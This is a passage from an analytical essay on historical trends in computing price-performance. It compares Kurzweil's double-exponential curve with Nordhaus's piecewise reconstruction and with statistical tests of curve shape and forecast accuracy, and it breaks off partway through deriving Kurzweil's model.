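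Records are also sensitive to mistakes. Averaging partly cancels errors in opposite directions, but a record series favors machines whose speed was overstated or whose price was understated. Such errors also keep later machines out of the series. If one data point is ten times too high and real price-performance doubles every two years, it will take more than six years for a correctly measured machine to beat it. Using a record series also doesn't settle how to define a calculation or price a rented mainframe, which must be decided before anyone can say which machine holds the record.

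### Most of the lists are related

Several groups have compiled long records of computing costs, and their results look broadly alike, largely because many of the groups started from Moravec's figures. AI Impacts traced some of these connections, and others appear in the compilers' own source notes.

| Compiler | Does it use Moravec's data? | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Yes, his online table and *Mind Children* | Chronologies of computing, *BYTE* magazine, a journal on computer history |
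| Nordhaus | Yes, for much of the data | Further historical research |
| Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee | Yes, for most of the data | Their own additions |
| Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber | Yes, by way of Koh and Magee | Their own additions up to 2014 |
| Gray | Yes | Larry Roberts and Gordon Bell |
| McCallum | Apparently not | Knight's survey and the trade magazine *Datamation* for machines of the late 1950s |
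| Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom | Apparently not | McCallum's list |

The risk of a shared error between Kurzweil's chart and Moravec's therefore extends to five of these seven records. Agreement among the five mainly shows that later compilers found no reason to change most of the data they inherited. AI Impacts listed checking Moravec's data as further work because so many people had reused it.

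Comparing the two families is more informative. According to AI Impacts, Nordhaus's data and Muehlhauser and Rieber's both show price-performance growing tenfold about every five years since 1940. Sandberg and Bostrom, working from McCallum's list, found a tenfold gain in MIPS per dollar every 5.6 years, give or take about 0.3 years. Like Nordhaus, they found that growth slowed in the 1970s and 1980s and then sped up. This agreement is some evidence that the faster growth of the 1990s isn't peculiar to Moravec's collection, but it doesn't answer Finney's objection, because weak machines would drop out of McCallum's list too. AI Impacts also suspects that the two families share some underlying sources.

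The choice of measure affected the result more than the choice of family did. When Sandberg and Bostrom measured performance in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS) on a standard benchmark instead of in MIPS, a tenfold gain took 7.7 years.

Researchers who share data still disagree about the shape of the curve. Gray saw three periods of exponential growth, with price-performance doubling every seven years before transistors, every 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985, and every year after that. Kurzweil reported a doubling every three years for the early century, more than twice Gray's rate for that period. McCallum's list can't be used to settle whose estimate is closer for those decades, because it begins in 1944. For the mechanical and relay machines before that date, Kurzweil, Nordhaus and Gray all depended at least partly on Moravec.

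## What did William Nordhaus find when he rebuilt the record?

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, started from Moravec's list, as most other compilers did, then checked it against manuals, company histories and army surveys. In the 2001 draft, *The Progress of Computing*, he complained that Moravec and Kurzweil had not explained their figures for the earliest machines and that he had received no useful answer to his inquiries. With help from Eric Weese, also at Yale, he found at least partial performance data for ten of the eighteen oldest devices. The draft covered 107 devices, and the published version, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, covers 253, including twelve from before 1940 for which Nordhaus considered the speed and price data reasonably reliable.

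The rebuilt record has a different shape from Kurzweil's curve. The price of calculation hardly fell before the Second World War, then fell fast but unevenly from around 1944 to 2006.

### A clerk with a pencil as the unit

Nordhaus divided the history into seven stages, from manual arithmetic to microprocessors. Kurzweil's chart doesn't include manual arithmetic. Nordhaus used it as the baseline for every later machine, defining one unit of computer power as the speed of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80.

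No single test works for both a clerk and a modern computer, so Nordhaus linked several. For devices up to about 1944, he mainly used the time per addition. For machines from World War II to the 1970s, he used formulas by Moravec and Knight. For later ones he used benchmarks, ending with the SPEC2000 suite, whose tasks include playing chess and recognizing faces. Where two measures covered the same machines, he could scale one to match the other and extend the index to later machines.

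Moravec's formula, as Nordhaus applied it, is:

power = (6 + log₂(memory) + word length ÷ 2) ÷ ((7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8)

The top line is an estimate of how many bits of information one operation handles. The bottom line is the average time per operation, in seconds, for a mix of seven additions to one multiplication. The clerk's average is (7 × 7 + 80) ÷ 8, or 16.1 seconds. A five-digit number is 16.6 bits long, and Nordhaus credited the clerk with 3.3 bits of quickly accessible memory, about one decimal digit. The top line is then 6 + 1.7 + 8.3, or 16.0, and dividing it by 16.1 gives almost exactly one.

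Knight based the mix of operations in his formula on 100 scientific problems and nine commercial programs, according to Nordhaus's 2002 draft, also called *The Progress of Computing*. Nordhaus could not find the underlying data, so nobody can now check the weights. The formula still covers many computers, because Knight followed his first survey with another 63 from 1963 to 1967.

An index with this many links could drift. To check for this, Ray Fair ran a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a 1.7-gigahertz Dell, which took 315 and 60 seconds respectively. Moravec's formula, applied to these times, makes the Dell 470 billion times as powerful as a clerk, compared with 410 billion times in the linked index. This 15% discrepancy is trivial after a rise of more than eleven orders of magnitude. However, the test compares only the two ends of the index, so it would miss errors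 in the middle that cancelled out.

### What an hour of adding cost

Kurzweil and Moravec divided a machine's speed by its purchase price. Nordhaus wanted to measure the cost of doing a calculation, so he also counted operating costs, including the operator's labour. He converted the purchase price into a yearly charge of 20%, half for interest and half for depreciation, and spread it over 2,000 hours of use.

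The 1909 Burroughs test shows how this works. A clerk on eight dollars a week needed nine minutes to list and add a column of figures by hand, and a minute and a half with the machine. If the clerk worked 48 hours a week, an hour of labor cost about 17 cents, so one unit of computer power cost 17 cents an hour by hand. A Burroughs Model 9 cost $359 in 1905, so the yearly charge was $72, or 3.6 cents an hour. The clerk and machine together cost a little over 20 cents an hour and worked six times as fast, so each unit cost 3.4 cents, about a fifth of the cost by hand.

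The clerk's labour accounts for more than four-fifths of the cost in this example. In the 2002 draft, labour made up about 4% of the total cost for the ENIAC, the room-sized vacuum-tube computer of 1946.

### Two trillion or seventy trillion

The total gain from hand calculation to the computers of 2006 depends on the standard:

- speed rose about 2 trillion times;
- calculation per constant dollar rose about 7 trillion times;
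- calculation per hour's wages rose about 73 trillion times.

The abstract gives a slightly wider range, from 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion, without explaining the difference. The third figure is ten times the second because wages rose about ten times as much as prices in general, so an hour's pay in 2006 bought more of nearly everything, including calculation.

Computing performance per constant dollar grew by an average of about 19% a year over a century and a half, but it grew at that rate in hardly any decade. To estimate the rate in each period, Nordhaus fitted the logarithm of the price with seven connected straight lines, a piecewise exponential whose growth rate could change in 1945 and every ten years after that. The next table converts his rates into doubling times and compares them with those from Kurzweil's formula, taken at the middle of each period except the first.

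| Period | Nordhaus's rate (logarithmic, per year) | Doubling time, Nordhaus | Doubling time, Kurzweil's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | over 100 years | 4.1 years in 1900, 2.4 in 1944 |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 1.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 0.9 years | 1.4 years |
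| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |

Logarithmic rates are smaller than ordinary growth rates when growth is fast. A quantity that doubles every year has an ordinary growth rate of 100% but a logarithmic rate of 69.3%. The 60.8% in the last row means that a dollar bought 84% more calculation each year, or equivalently that the price of a calculation fell by 46% a year. Anyone comparing studies of computer prices has to check which of the three percentages each author used.

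Fitting a chain of straight lines turns even a smooth curve into steps, so steps alone are not evidence of sudden change. Their order is more informative, because on a double exponential every line would be steeper than the one before. After 1945, Nordhaus's lines instead got shallower for three decades in a row. His doubling time rose from 1.5 years to 3.2, while the doubling time in Kurzweil's formula fell from 2.2 years to 1.5. Nordhaus's doubling time then dropped below a year.

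Only the changes in 1945 and 1985, both accelerations, are clearly distinguishable from noise. Nordhaus also estimated the date of the main break from the data. The best fit was 1944, although neighboring years fit nearly as well.

Nordhaus's estimate of annual growth in price-performance before 1945 has a standard error of one percentage point, so the upper limit of its 95% confidence interval is about 2.6%. At that rate, price-performance would have slightly less than tripled between 1900 and 1940. Kurzweil's formula multiplies it by 6,000 over the same period. The estimate and the formula can't both be roughly right, even if Nordhaus greatly understated the uncertainty in his early data.

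### The slow decades in the middle

The postwar slowdown also appears in both drafts, at slightly different dates. The 2001 draft put average growth at 55% a year from 1940 to 2001, but only 17% in the 1960s and 23% in the 1970s, followed by nearly 60% from 1980 on. The 2002 draft, which covered 187 devices, raised the rates to 30% for the 1960s, 29% for the 1970s, 70% for the 1980s and 80% from 1990. The published rates, converted to ordinary annual growth, are 44% for 1965–1975, 24% for 1975–1985, 110% for 1985–1995 and 84% after that.

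The versions differ partly because their periods begin and end in different years. In the drafts the slope could change in 1940, 1950 and so on, and in the published version in 1945, 1955 and so on. Nordhaus compared the median machine of each decade with that of the next, which also shows the pace dropping after the 1960s and recovering strongly in the 1990s. He could not determine the exact timing or cause of the slowdown.

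Competition may explain part of the mid-1980s acceleration, as Hal Finney suspected it did in Moravec's chart. Nordhaus used every machine he could document, not only the record holders, and he noticed the same narrowing that Moravec had. Performance per dollar differed greatly among the devices of 1900 but very little among those of the 1990s. If the narrowing raised the average machine's performance per dollar by 0.75 orders of magnitude over ten years, as in the earlier example, it would add 17 points to the logarithmic growth rate, about a third of the 53-point rise in 1985.

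### Moravec's missing thousandfold

Nordhaus found progress of "perhaps a factor of 10" from the skilled clerk to the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s, while Moravec reported a thousandfold gain between 1900 and 1940.

Part of the gap arises because Moravec's caption in *Figure from ROBOT, Moravec, Oxford, 1998, Chapter 3* (1998) reports the thousandfold gain as one in speed, not speed per dollar. In the accompanying essay, he described the next gain, a millionfold increase from 1940 to 1980, as one in the computation available at a given cost. The two gains therefore can't be joined into one curve, and the four-year doubling time that the thousandfold gain seems to imply is not a doubling time for price-performance.

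A large disagreement about speed remains. In Nordhaus's data, the best machines before the war were between ten and a hundred times as fast as hand calculation, not a thousand. The appendix to the 2002 draft lists the machines individually. The last two columns of the table below give the cost of the same amount of calculation in 1996 dollars.

| Machine | Speed (clerk = 1) | Hardware only | Hardware and labour |
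|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk with a pencil (1890) | 1 | under $1 | $16,400 |
| Burroughs Model 9 (1905) | 7 | $634 | $3,620 |
| Adding Tabulator (1907) | 54 | $511 | $889 |
| Victor Model 110 (1919) | 5 | $117 | $5,590 |
| IBM 601 (1933) | 38 | $1,580 | $2,480 |
| ENIAC (1946) | 40,000 | $63 | $65 |
| PDP-1 (1960) | 1.9 million | $0.20 | $0.25 |

The Adding Tabulator, a punched-card machine, was faster in 1907 than the IBM 601 was in 1933. When labour is included, no later machine in the appendix calculated more cheaply until the Atanasoff–Berry Computer of 1942, at $322. A series of record-low costs drawn from these machines would therefore have no new entry for 35 years.

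A second explanation is that Moravec may have rated the oldest machines too low. Nordhaus kept Moravec's figures where Weese could not find independent data. They make the Monroe Calculator of 1911 only 0.6 times as fast as a clerk with a pencil, and an IBM tabulator of 1919 barely faster than the clerk. It is hard to see why anyone would have bought machines this slow, yet manufacturers had made some 900,000 calculating devices by 1920. If Moravec did rate them too low, his chart starts too low, and the climb to the 1940s looks steeper than it was.

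The choice of operation could also make the climb look larger at its other end. Bell Labs' Model I, a relay machine of 1939, did ten additions a second, over 140 times the clerk's rate. But Nordhaus's index combines addition and multiplication, and the machine's listed multiplication time is so long that the index rates it only ten times as fast as the clerk. According to a note in the draft, an earlier historian may have confused ordinary multiplication with the multiplication of complex numbers, which takes several steps. If so, the true figure is between ten and 140. Moravec did not explain his early figures, so nobody can say how much each of these choices contributed to his thousandfold increase.

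A contest in Tokyo in 1946 supports the lower estimates. The US Army's most expert operator of the electric calculator in Japan faced an abacus champion from the postal ministry. The champion averaged 75 seconds to add fifty numbers, against 120 for the calculator operator, and won four of the five events. Nordhaus rated the champion at about four and a half times the speed of hand calculation and thought ordinary users would gain much less. The result reflects the champion's skill as much as the abacus, but a calculator hundreds of times as fast as a clerk would have won.

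Nordhaus warned that his figures for the years before 1945 are subject to large errors, and that estimates for the same machine differ by as much as a factor of three. An error of that size could make a tenfold gain look thirtyfold, but not thousandfold.

### Does the break survive without wages?

Since the early costs are mostly wages, the wartime break could reflect machines no longer needing a clerk for every number. The table's hardware column, which excludes labour, gives a rough check. There, the cost of the same calculation falls from $585 for the Odhner calculator of 1874 to $117 for the Victor of 1919, a fivefold gain in 45 years. The ENIAC's hardware cost is $63, less than a twofold gain over the Victor, a $100 adding machine. So most of the sudden jump in the 1940s comes from saving labour.

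But the change of slope remains. From the Odhner to the ENIAC, hardware cost fell about ninefold in 72 years, halving about every 22 years. From the ENIAC to the PDP-1, a transistor computer, it fell about 300-fold in 14 years, halving every 1.7 years. Comparing single machines is crude, especially because the ENIAC was a one-off. IBM's 604, a vacuum-tube calculator of 1948, cost only $5 on the same measure, which would put even more of the progress right after the war.

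The flat stretch and the break produce much of the upward bend over the century. A smooth curve such as a double exponential, fitted to a flat line followed by a steep one, will bend upward and seem to show growth accelerating decade by decade. If Nordhaus is right, there was no such gradual acceleration before the war, and a much faster technology later replaced a slow one. A direct statistical comparison is needed to tell whether a smooth curve still fits the whole record better than joined lines.

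### War, depression and the trend

Steve Jurvetson draws the opposite lesson from the chart. In his commentary on steve.blog, he calls the pace of innovation "exogenous to the economy", meaning that economic events don't affect it. He writes that the Great Depression, the world wars and various recessions made no meaningful difference to the long-term path, and that the trend emerges even though companies' fortunes swing wildly.

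The wartime break contradicts this for the Second World War. The doubling time fell from probably several decades or more before the war to less than two years after it, which is probably the largest change in the record.

It is less clear whether the war caused the change. Governments paid for some of the decisive machines. The US Army spent $487,000 on the ENIAC, and British codebreakers began using the Colossus in early 1944. But Konrad Zuse had finished his Z1 in Germany in 1938, and Bell Labs had its relay computer by 1939, before the United States entered the war. Nordhaus attributed the break to a group of inventions that came together around that time, including relays, vacuum tubes and the idea of storing a program in memory. Those inventions might have produced a similar break a few years later in peacetime. In that case, Jurvetson could be right that technology has its own momentum,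 but the path would still not be the smooth one he describes.

The evidence is too thin to show whether the Depression slowed progress in computing. Kurzweil's formula rises about 0.1 orders of magnitude a year around 1930, so a complete halt for ten years would put the next data points one order of magnitude below the curve. The two computers compared earlier, both from 1959, differ by almost that much. Nordhaus's 2002 appendix also has only two devices from 1930 to 1937. In his account, computing was making little progress that the Depression could have interrupted.

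Recessions since the war usually lasted a year or two. Nordhaus's regression can't detect their effect because its slope changes only once a decade, and readers can't see it on Kurzweil's chart because the chart covers so many orders of magnitude. Jurvetson's claim may well hold for these recessions, but neither source tests it.

### What the index leaves out

Nordhaus wanted to track the price of a fixed set of tasks, weighted by their importance to users, but no such data exist and the tasks kept changing. His index mostly measures addition in 1910 and complex programs in 2000. He argued that this shift probably understates progress. The gain is about the same when measured by addition alone, but it would be larger for modern tasks, such as simulating the physics of quarks, because early machines could not do them at all.

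He also left out whatever a calculation needs besides the machine and its operator. An adding machine needed little more than a roll of paper, but a modern computer needs software, programming languages and data networks, and he counted neither their cost nor their contribution. Nor did he account for reliability, size or portability.

The measured rate of improvement depends on the benchmark. Over eleven months in 1998 and 1999, the performance per dollar of the same thirty personal computers improved at a yearly rate of 38% on one office test and 24% on another. From 1992 to 2002, a series of tests designed for personal computers showed a logarithmic growth rate of 52% (a doubling every 1.3 years), against 62% (every 1.1 years) for Nordhaus's index. If the tests for personal computers are the better guide, the acceleration at the end of the century was somewhat weaker than his main results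 suggest.

His index differs much more from official statistics. Between 1969 and 2004, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's price index for computers and peripherals fell by 18.7% a year relative to prices in general. Nordhaus's price of computer power fell by 50.7% a year over nearly the same period. Because both rates are logarithmic, over 35 years the official one gives a gain of about 700 times and Nordhaus's about 50 million times.

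He offered two explanations. First, government statisticians adjust computer prices for the quality of components, such as memory and disk size, and their formulas contained no direct measure of how fast the machine completes a task. Second, computers do much more than compute. In late 2005 a Pentium 4 processor cost $218 and the Dell computer around it cost $809. The other $591 paid for the disk drives, software, case and other items, whose prices fall more slowly.

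Nordhaus considered the second explanation the more important, but his example suggests that its effect is small. If computation made up all of a computer's price in 1965 and only a quarter in 2005, removing the rest would raise the yearly decline from 45% to 48%, which accounts for three points of the 32-point gap. Printers and other peripherals in the official index account for about three more, according to an estimate for 1987 to 1998 in the 2002 draft. Most of the gap must come from measuring components instead of speed, or from benchmarks that overstate what buyers gained.

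## Do the historical data fit a double exponential better than other curves?

Kurzweil drew one smooth curve through his data on computing machines, while Nordhaus drew connected straight lines through his. Neither published a test of the other's shape on the same data. Nagy and colleagues published such a test in 2011 and found strong evidence that computing had grown faster than exponentially, but almost none that favored a double exponential over the alternatives.

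### Letting the line bend

The data came from Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee, who in 2006 had collected records for three tasks: storing information, sending it and calculating with it. They used two measures for each task, one of performance and one that takes cost into account. For calculation, these are MIPS and MIPS per dollar, in 2004 dollars, and the machines range from mechanical calculators to supercomputers. Five of the six series begin in the nineteenth century. Koh and Magee kept only record-setting machines and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each series, which gave each measure a single growth rate for its whole history.

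An ordinary straight-line fit assumes that the points scatter independently around the line, but on these charts they rarely do. If a machine from 1950 lies above the trend, a machine from 1952 probably does too, because the two share a technology and perhaps a mistake in the figures compiled for them. A run of such points at the end of a record can look like a bend, and an analyst who counts each point as separate evidence will be too confident that the bend is real. Nagy and colleagues examined the deviations from straight lines and found that the trends were curved and that the errors were not independent.

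Their own model therefore allows for correlated errors, with a correlation that fades exponentially as the gap in years grows. If the fading time is ten years, the errors of two machines built five years apart have a correlation of 0.61, and those of machines twenty years apart only 0.14. For the trend itself they used a flexible curve:

y = (1 + λ(α + β·t))^(1/λ)

Here y is performance and t is time, while α and β set the starting level and the pace. The shape parameter λ determines how the curve bends. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes ordinary exponential growth. A positive λ gives slower growth than an exponential, and a negative λ gives the hyperbola.

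The doubling time on this curve changes by 0.693 × λ years every year, so even a small λ matters. Kurzweil's doubling times of "three years, two years, one year" fall by about 0.02 years per year, which corresponds to a λ of about −0.03.

Nagy and colleagues found a statistically significant negative λ for all six measures, so they rejected the constant growth rates that Koh and Magee had assumed. Each fitted hyperbola also implies a date at which performance becomes infinite, but the margins of error were too wide for these dates to be meaningful.

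Nagy and colleagues offered a possible reason for this family of curves. If a record-breaking machine needs many separate advances, each finished at a random date, it appears when the last of them is ready. The date of the last of many independent events usually follows one of three standard probability distributions. The researchers derived the technology's cost from the probability that the innovation has arrived by a given date, assuming that the costs of independent technologies add up. Depending on the distribution, performance grows as a power of time, exponentially or hyperbolically, but not double-exponentially. The link between cost and timing is an assumption, so the derivation gives the hyperbola only modest support.

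### A penalty for extra constants

A λ below zero rules out a steady exponential but doesn't show that a hyperbola fits better than other accelerating curves. Nagy and colleagues therefore fitted a double exponential and a piecewise exponential to the same six series. Steve Jurvetson had warned them that anyone who picks the segments by eye can tell "any choice of stories", so they estimated the year of the break from the data.

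To penalize the curves with more constants, they used the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = (number of constants) × ln(number of data points) − 2 × ln(likelihood)

A lower score is better. The likelihood measures how probable the observed data are if the fitted curve is right. The exponential has four constants, two for the line and two for the errors. The hyperbola and the double exponential have five, and the piecewise exponential has six.

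With 50 data points, each extra constant adds ln 50, or about 3.9, to the score, so it has to make the data about seven times as probable to compensate. The AIC, an older criterion, adds only 2 per constant, so the data need to be only about 2.7 times as probable. Nagy and colleagues tried both criteria and got similar results.

The piecewise exponential scored better than the hyperbola on five of the six measures, including both measures of computing. The exception was bandwidth. The double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola on four of the six. Those two curves have the same number of constants and therefore the same penalty, so the hyperbola scored better on those four because it fit the data more closely.

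None of these gaps was large enough to establish a ranking. A BIC difference of two, for example, corresponds to odds of less than three to one. Nagy and colleagues placed the double exponential third "in a very close race" and did not rule out that it might predict best.

They also compared the exponential directly with the piecewise exponential and rejected the exponential for all six measures. The evidence for a break is probably somewhat weaker than their test suggests, because the standard form of the test they used doesn't account for a search through every possible break year. Such a search will find a break that improves the fit even in a record that has none.

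Nagy and colleagues expected the piecewise exponential to forecast badly, even though it scored well, because if a record can contain two trends, nothing in the model prevents a third from starting next year. Jim Gray had already drawn three trends in *What Next?*. Unlike Nordhaus, Nagy and colleagues did not treat their break years as technological revolutions.

Koh and Magee's result favors Kurzweil's double exponential over a constant growth rate since 1900, but a single change in the growth rate in the 1940s could also have produced it. Most of their figures come from Moravec. If he rated the oldest machines too low, correcting those ratings would show slower growth at the start of the record and strengthen the case for a single change.

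### How two straight lines pass for a curve

An invented record shows why the curves are hard to tell apart. AI Impacts read a later extension of Koh and Magee's data as showing a gain of 2.4 orders of magnitude in the 48 years before the 1940s and 14.2 in the 74 years from 1940. That is about 0.05 orders of magnitude a year before 1940 and 0.2 a year afterwards, or a doubling every six years and then every year and a half. The invented record grows at exactly these two rounded rates from 1900 to 2000, switching in 1940. Other curves can then be fitted to it by least squares, using one point per decade.

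The best double exponential is L = −4.53 + 4.07 × 1.167^(t/10), where t is the number of years since 1900. The table also gives the best single straight line.

| Year | Joined lines (the true record) | Double exponential | Single straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.0 | −0.5 | −1.9 |
| 1920 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1940 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 1960 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| 1980 | 10.0 | 9.5 | 9.7 |
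| 2000 | 14.0 | 14.5 | 12.6 |
| 2020 (extrapolated) | 18.0 | 21.4 | 15.5 |

The double exponential is off by one order of magnitude at the break and by about half an order or less elsewhere. Real machines from the same year differ by as much, so the curve would appear to fit the data well on a printed chart.

A double exponential fitted to a record with only two doubling times, and one sudden change between them, would also misstate the growth rate. The fitted curve has a doubling time of 4.8 years in 1900, 2.2 in 1950 and 1.0 in 2000. Kurzweil's formula gives 4.1, 2.2 and 1.2 years for the same dates, which he took as evidence of steady acceleration. A record with one break can therefore produce nearly the same figures. This doesn't prove that the data for his machines contain a break, but his fitted formula can't be used as evidence against one.

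Three kinds of data would help to distinguish the joined lines from the curve. Better figures for the period before 1940 would be the most direct evidence, because the lines rise by one order of magnitude in each twenty-year stretch, while the curve rises by 1.5 and then 2.0. Data on postwar machines could be enough on their own, because the lines rise by 4.0 orders of magnitude in each of the three stretches after 1940, while the curve rises by 2.7, 3.7 and then 5.1. Data from after 2000 would also help, because by 2020 the curve is more than two thousand times as high as the lines.

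The number of machines matters less than the independence of their errors. If fifty machines scattered independently around the two lines by half an order of magnitude, the data would typically be about ten billion times as probable under the lines as under the curve, which would settle the question. If errors came in long runs, so that fifty machines provided only as much information as ten independent ones, the ratio would drop to about a hundred. Fewer early machines or a gentler break would reduce it further. This partly explains why Nagy and colleagues could not rank the shapes even with a century of records.

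### What a high R² hides

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil supported his exponential trends with R², a number between zero and one that is often read as the quality of a fit. Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts growth processes, objected in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that a high R² does not show that a curve has the right shape. He drew two straight lines, one steep and one nearly flat, that are perfectly correlated even though neither would be an acceptable description of the other.

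His example applies to the plain correlation coefficient, which doesn't depend on the line's slope or height. R² for a least-squares fit is the share of the data's variation that the curve accounts for, so a nearly flat line fitted to steep data could not have a high R². His warning still holds for charts like Kurzweil's, because the data span so many orders of magnitude that large errors are a small share of the total variation. In the invented record above, the single straight line has an R² of 0.94, although it is wrong by a factor of about eighty in both 1900 and 1940. The double exponential is also the wrong shape, but it has an R² of 0.99.

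Modis preferred to add up the squared differences between the curve and the data, or to use chi-square, which first scales each difference by the expected size of the error. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) applied chi-square to US gross domestic product, which Kurzweil had plotted as an exponential with an R² close to one. An S-curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off, fit much better, with a chi-square of 1,112 against 3,250 for the exponential. But an S-curve also has an extra adjustable constant, which helps it fit the data, so chi-square alone doesn't show which curve is right either.

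Modis also thought that Kurzweil obtained double exponentials only by dividing by price. He argued that processor performance rises along one S-curve while cost falls along another, and that their ratio need not be a double exponential. On a logarithmic chart, dividing by a falling price adds the price's decline to the rise in performance. If performance grows exponentially throughout, while the price first holds steady and then begins to fall exponentially, price-performance climbs at one rate and later at a faster one, so the chart looks like two straight lines joined by a rounded bend. But dividing by price can't be the whole explanation, since Nagy and colleagues found superexponential growth in MIPS, which doesn't include price.

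### The postwar machines by themselves

McCallum's list begins in 1944, so it leaves out the doubtful early machines and the wartime break. In the Future of Humanity Institute's *Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimated that MIPS per dollar rose tenfold every 5.6 years overall (a doubling time of 1.7 years). They also fitted exponentials to twenty-year windows of the list, and the results fell into two or three groups, in which a tenfold gain took roughly 4.4, 8.7 and 3.5 years.

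Those figures correspond to doubling times of about 1.3, 2.6 and 1.1 years. Growth was slowest in the 1970s and 1980s, whereas in Kurzweil's formula the doubling time fell smoothly through those decades. A single break around 1940 doesn't fit either, because the growth rate after it would have been constant.

Sandberg and Bostrom suggested that the slowdown came from cheap home computers, which had weaker processors. When they fitted computers of similar price together, a tenfold gain took between 4.3 and 7.1 years, depending on the price group, and the cheapest machines improved fastest. If weak machines caused the slowdown, the best price-performance on the market may have improved more steadily than the list as a whole.

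They described the trend as "possibly accelerating" but did not include acceleration in their forecasts, which assumed a tenfold gain every 3.5 to 8.7 years. Over twenty years, the slow end of that range gives a gain of about 200 times and the fast end about 500,000 times. Even with a constant rate, the forecast therefore depends heavily on the historical period used to estimate that rate.

Over a few decades, a straight line on a logarithmic plot fits well enough that many writers still call the trend exponential. In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber extended Koh and Magee's series to 2014 and labelled it "still exponential". They noted that Tuomi had used the word strictly and Kurzweil very loosely, which explains part of the disagreement between the two. Jurvetson, whose chart is derived from Kurzweil's, writes in *Moore's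 Law over 125 Years* that a general capability such as computation tends to follow "a pure exponential". *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), a later paper from Magee's group, cites Nordhaus's 2007 study as evidence for constant yearly rates, despite the break he found.

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) suggests a way to reconcile these views. Given the long records of Nordhaus and of Nagy and colleagues, constant exponential improvement might be a reasonable approximation only over periods of fifty years or less.

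### Forecasting data that the curve has not seen

All the fits so far use the same data to choose a curve and to judge it. In a harder test, called hindcasting, the analyst fits a formula to the data up to some past date and compares its forecasts for later years with what happened.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared how well six formulas forecast the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, each with 10 to 39 years of data. The formulas included a generalized version of Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time, and Wright's law, in which cost depends on how many units manufacturers have made so far. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. The two laws give nearly the same results because production also tends to grow exponentially. *How well do experience curves predict technological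 progress?* (2017) reported that in most cases their forecasts also err in the same direction and by similar amounts.

Nordhaus's formula combining the two laws fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from their comparison. Its extra term had let it fit chance patterns in the past data that didn't continue. The extra constant in a double exponential carries the same risk, though Nagy and colleagues did not test that curve.

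Farmer and Lafond studied how quickly forecasts go wrong. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift: each year it falls by a typical amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. In the simplest version, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead, made from m yearly changes, is proportional to

τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from misjudging the typical yearly fall. They tested this on 53 technologies, with more than 6,000 forecasts of up to twenty years. The errors grew with the horizon as expected, but were larger than the simplest version of the model predicts, because a good or bad year tends to carry over into the next.

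In their data, the cost of a transistor fell at a logarithmic rate of 50% a year over 38 years. Extending that trend for twenty years gives a further fall by a factor of about 22,000, but with their correction for carried-over shocks, the 95% range runs from about 600 to 800,000. Seven years ahead, the range is a factor of six in either direction. The steady and accelerating forecasts for 2023 to 2030 discussed earlier differ by a factor of about twenty. If computing prices are about as volatile as transistor prices, less than a decade of new data could therefore clearly favor one of those forecasts.

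Two of Farmer and Lafond's other findings are weak evidence against adding acceleration to a forecast. Their forecast errors shrank as they used longer histories, up to the 16 years they could test widely, whereas quickly changing growth rates would have made old data misleading. Beyond eleven years, progress also tended to be slightly slower than the steady trend implied. However, most of the 53 technologies are chemicals and only four are electronic hardware, so neither finding is strong evidence about computers in particular.

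Extrapolating a double exponential is risky because any error in estimating the growth of the growth rate produces an error in L that grows exponentially with the horizon. An error in the slope of a straight line on the chart produces an error in L that grows only in proportion to the horizon.

Nordhaus's published rates allow a rough test of how well a double exponential would have forecast later growth in computing. The test samples the height of his joined lines every ten years from 1905, stops in 1975 or 1985, and fits a double exponential to the points up to then. For comparison, a second forecast continues from the last point in a straight line at the average pace since 1945. The table gives each forecast's error in orders of magnitude.

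| Data up to | Forecast for | Double exponential | Average pace since 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 1985 | 3.4 too high | 0.9 too high |
| 1975 | 1995 | 7.0 too high | 0.6 too low |
| 1985 | 1995 | 0.3 too high | 1.6 too low |
| 1985 | 2006 | 1.9 too high | 2.8 too low |

The double exponential forecasts much worse than the straight line when fitted to data through 1975, but better when fitted to data through 1985. The test puts it at a disadvantage in one respect, because Nordhaus's flat prewar record forces a very sharp bend, and Kurzweil's steeper early data would have given a gentler one. Its success from 1985 was also partly luck, since growth happened to speed up just after the cutoff. The most worrying result for a forecaster is that the ten extra years of data lowered the double-exponential forecast for 1995 by nearly seven orders of magnitude, compared with about one for the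 straight line.

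## Does Kurzweil's theory explain an accelerating rate?

The historical records don't show which curve is right, so it matters whether there is a good reason to expect a double exponential. Kurzweil offered two arguments. In the appendix to his 2005 book, he derived the curve from equations in which computers help to improve computers. In several essays, he argued that a new technology takes over whenever an old one reaches its limits. The equations give a double exponential only under an assumption that the evidence on research contradicts, and with realistic spending figures they predict a far faster acceleration than the one on the chart. The argument from successive technologies gives a reason for growth to continue but not for it to speed up.

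### Computers that help to design computers

The model in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* has three variables. V is computing power per unit cost, the quantity on the chart. W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, and t is time. The simplest version has two equations:

V = c₁·W

dW/dt = c₂·V

The first makes computing power proportional to knowledge. The second makes the rate at which knowledge grows proportional to computing power, since better computers help people to design the next ones. Substituting one into the other gives:

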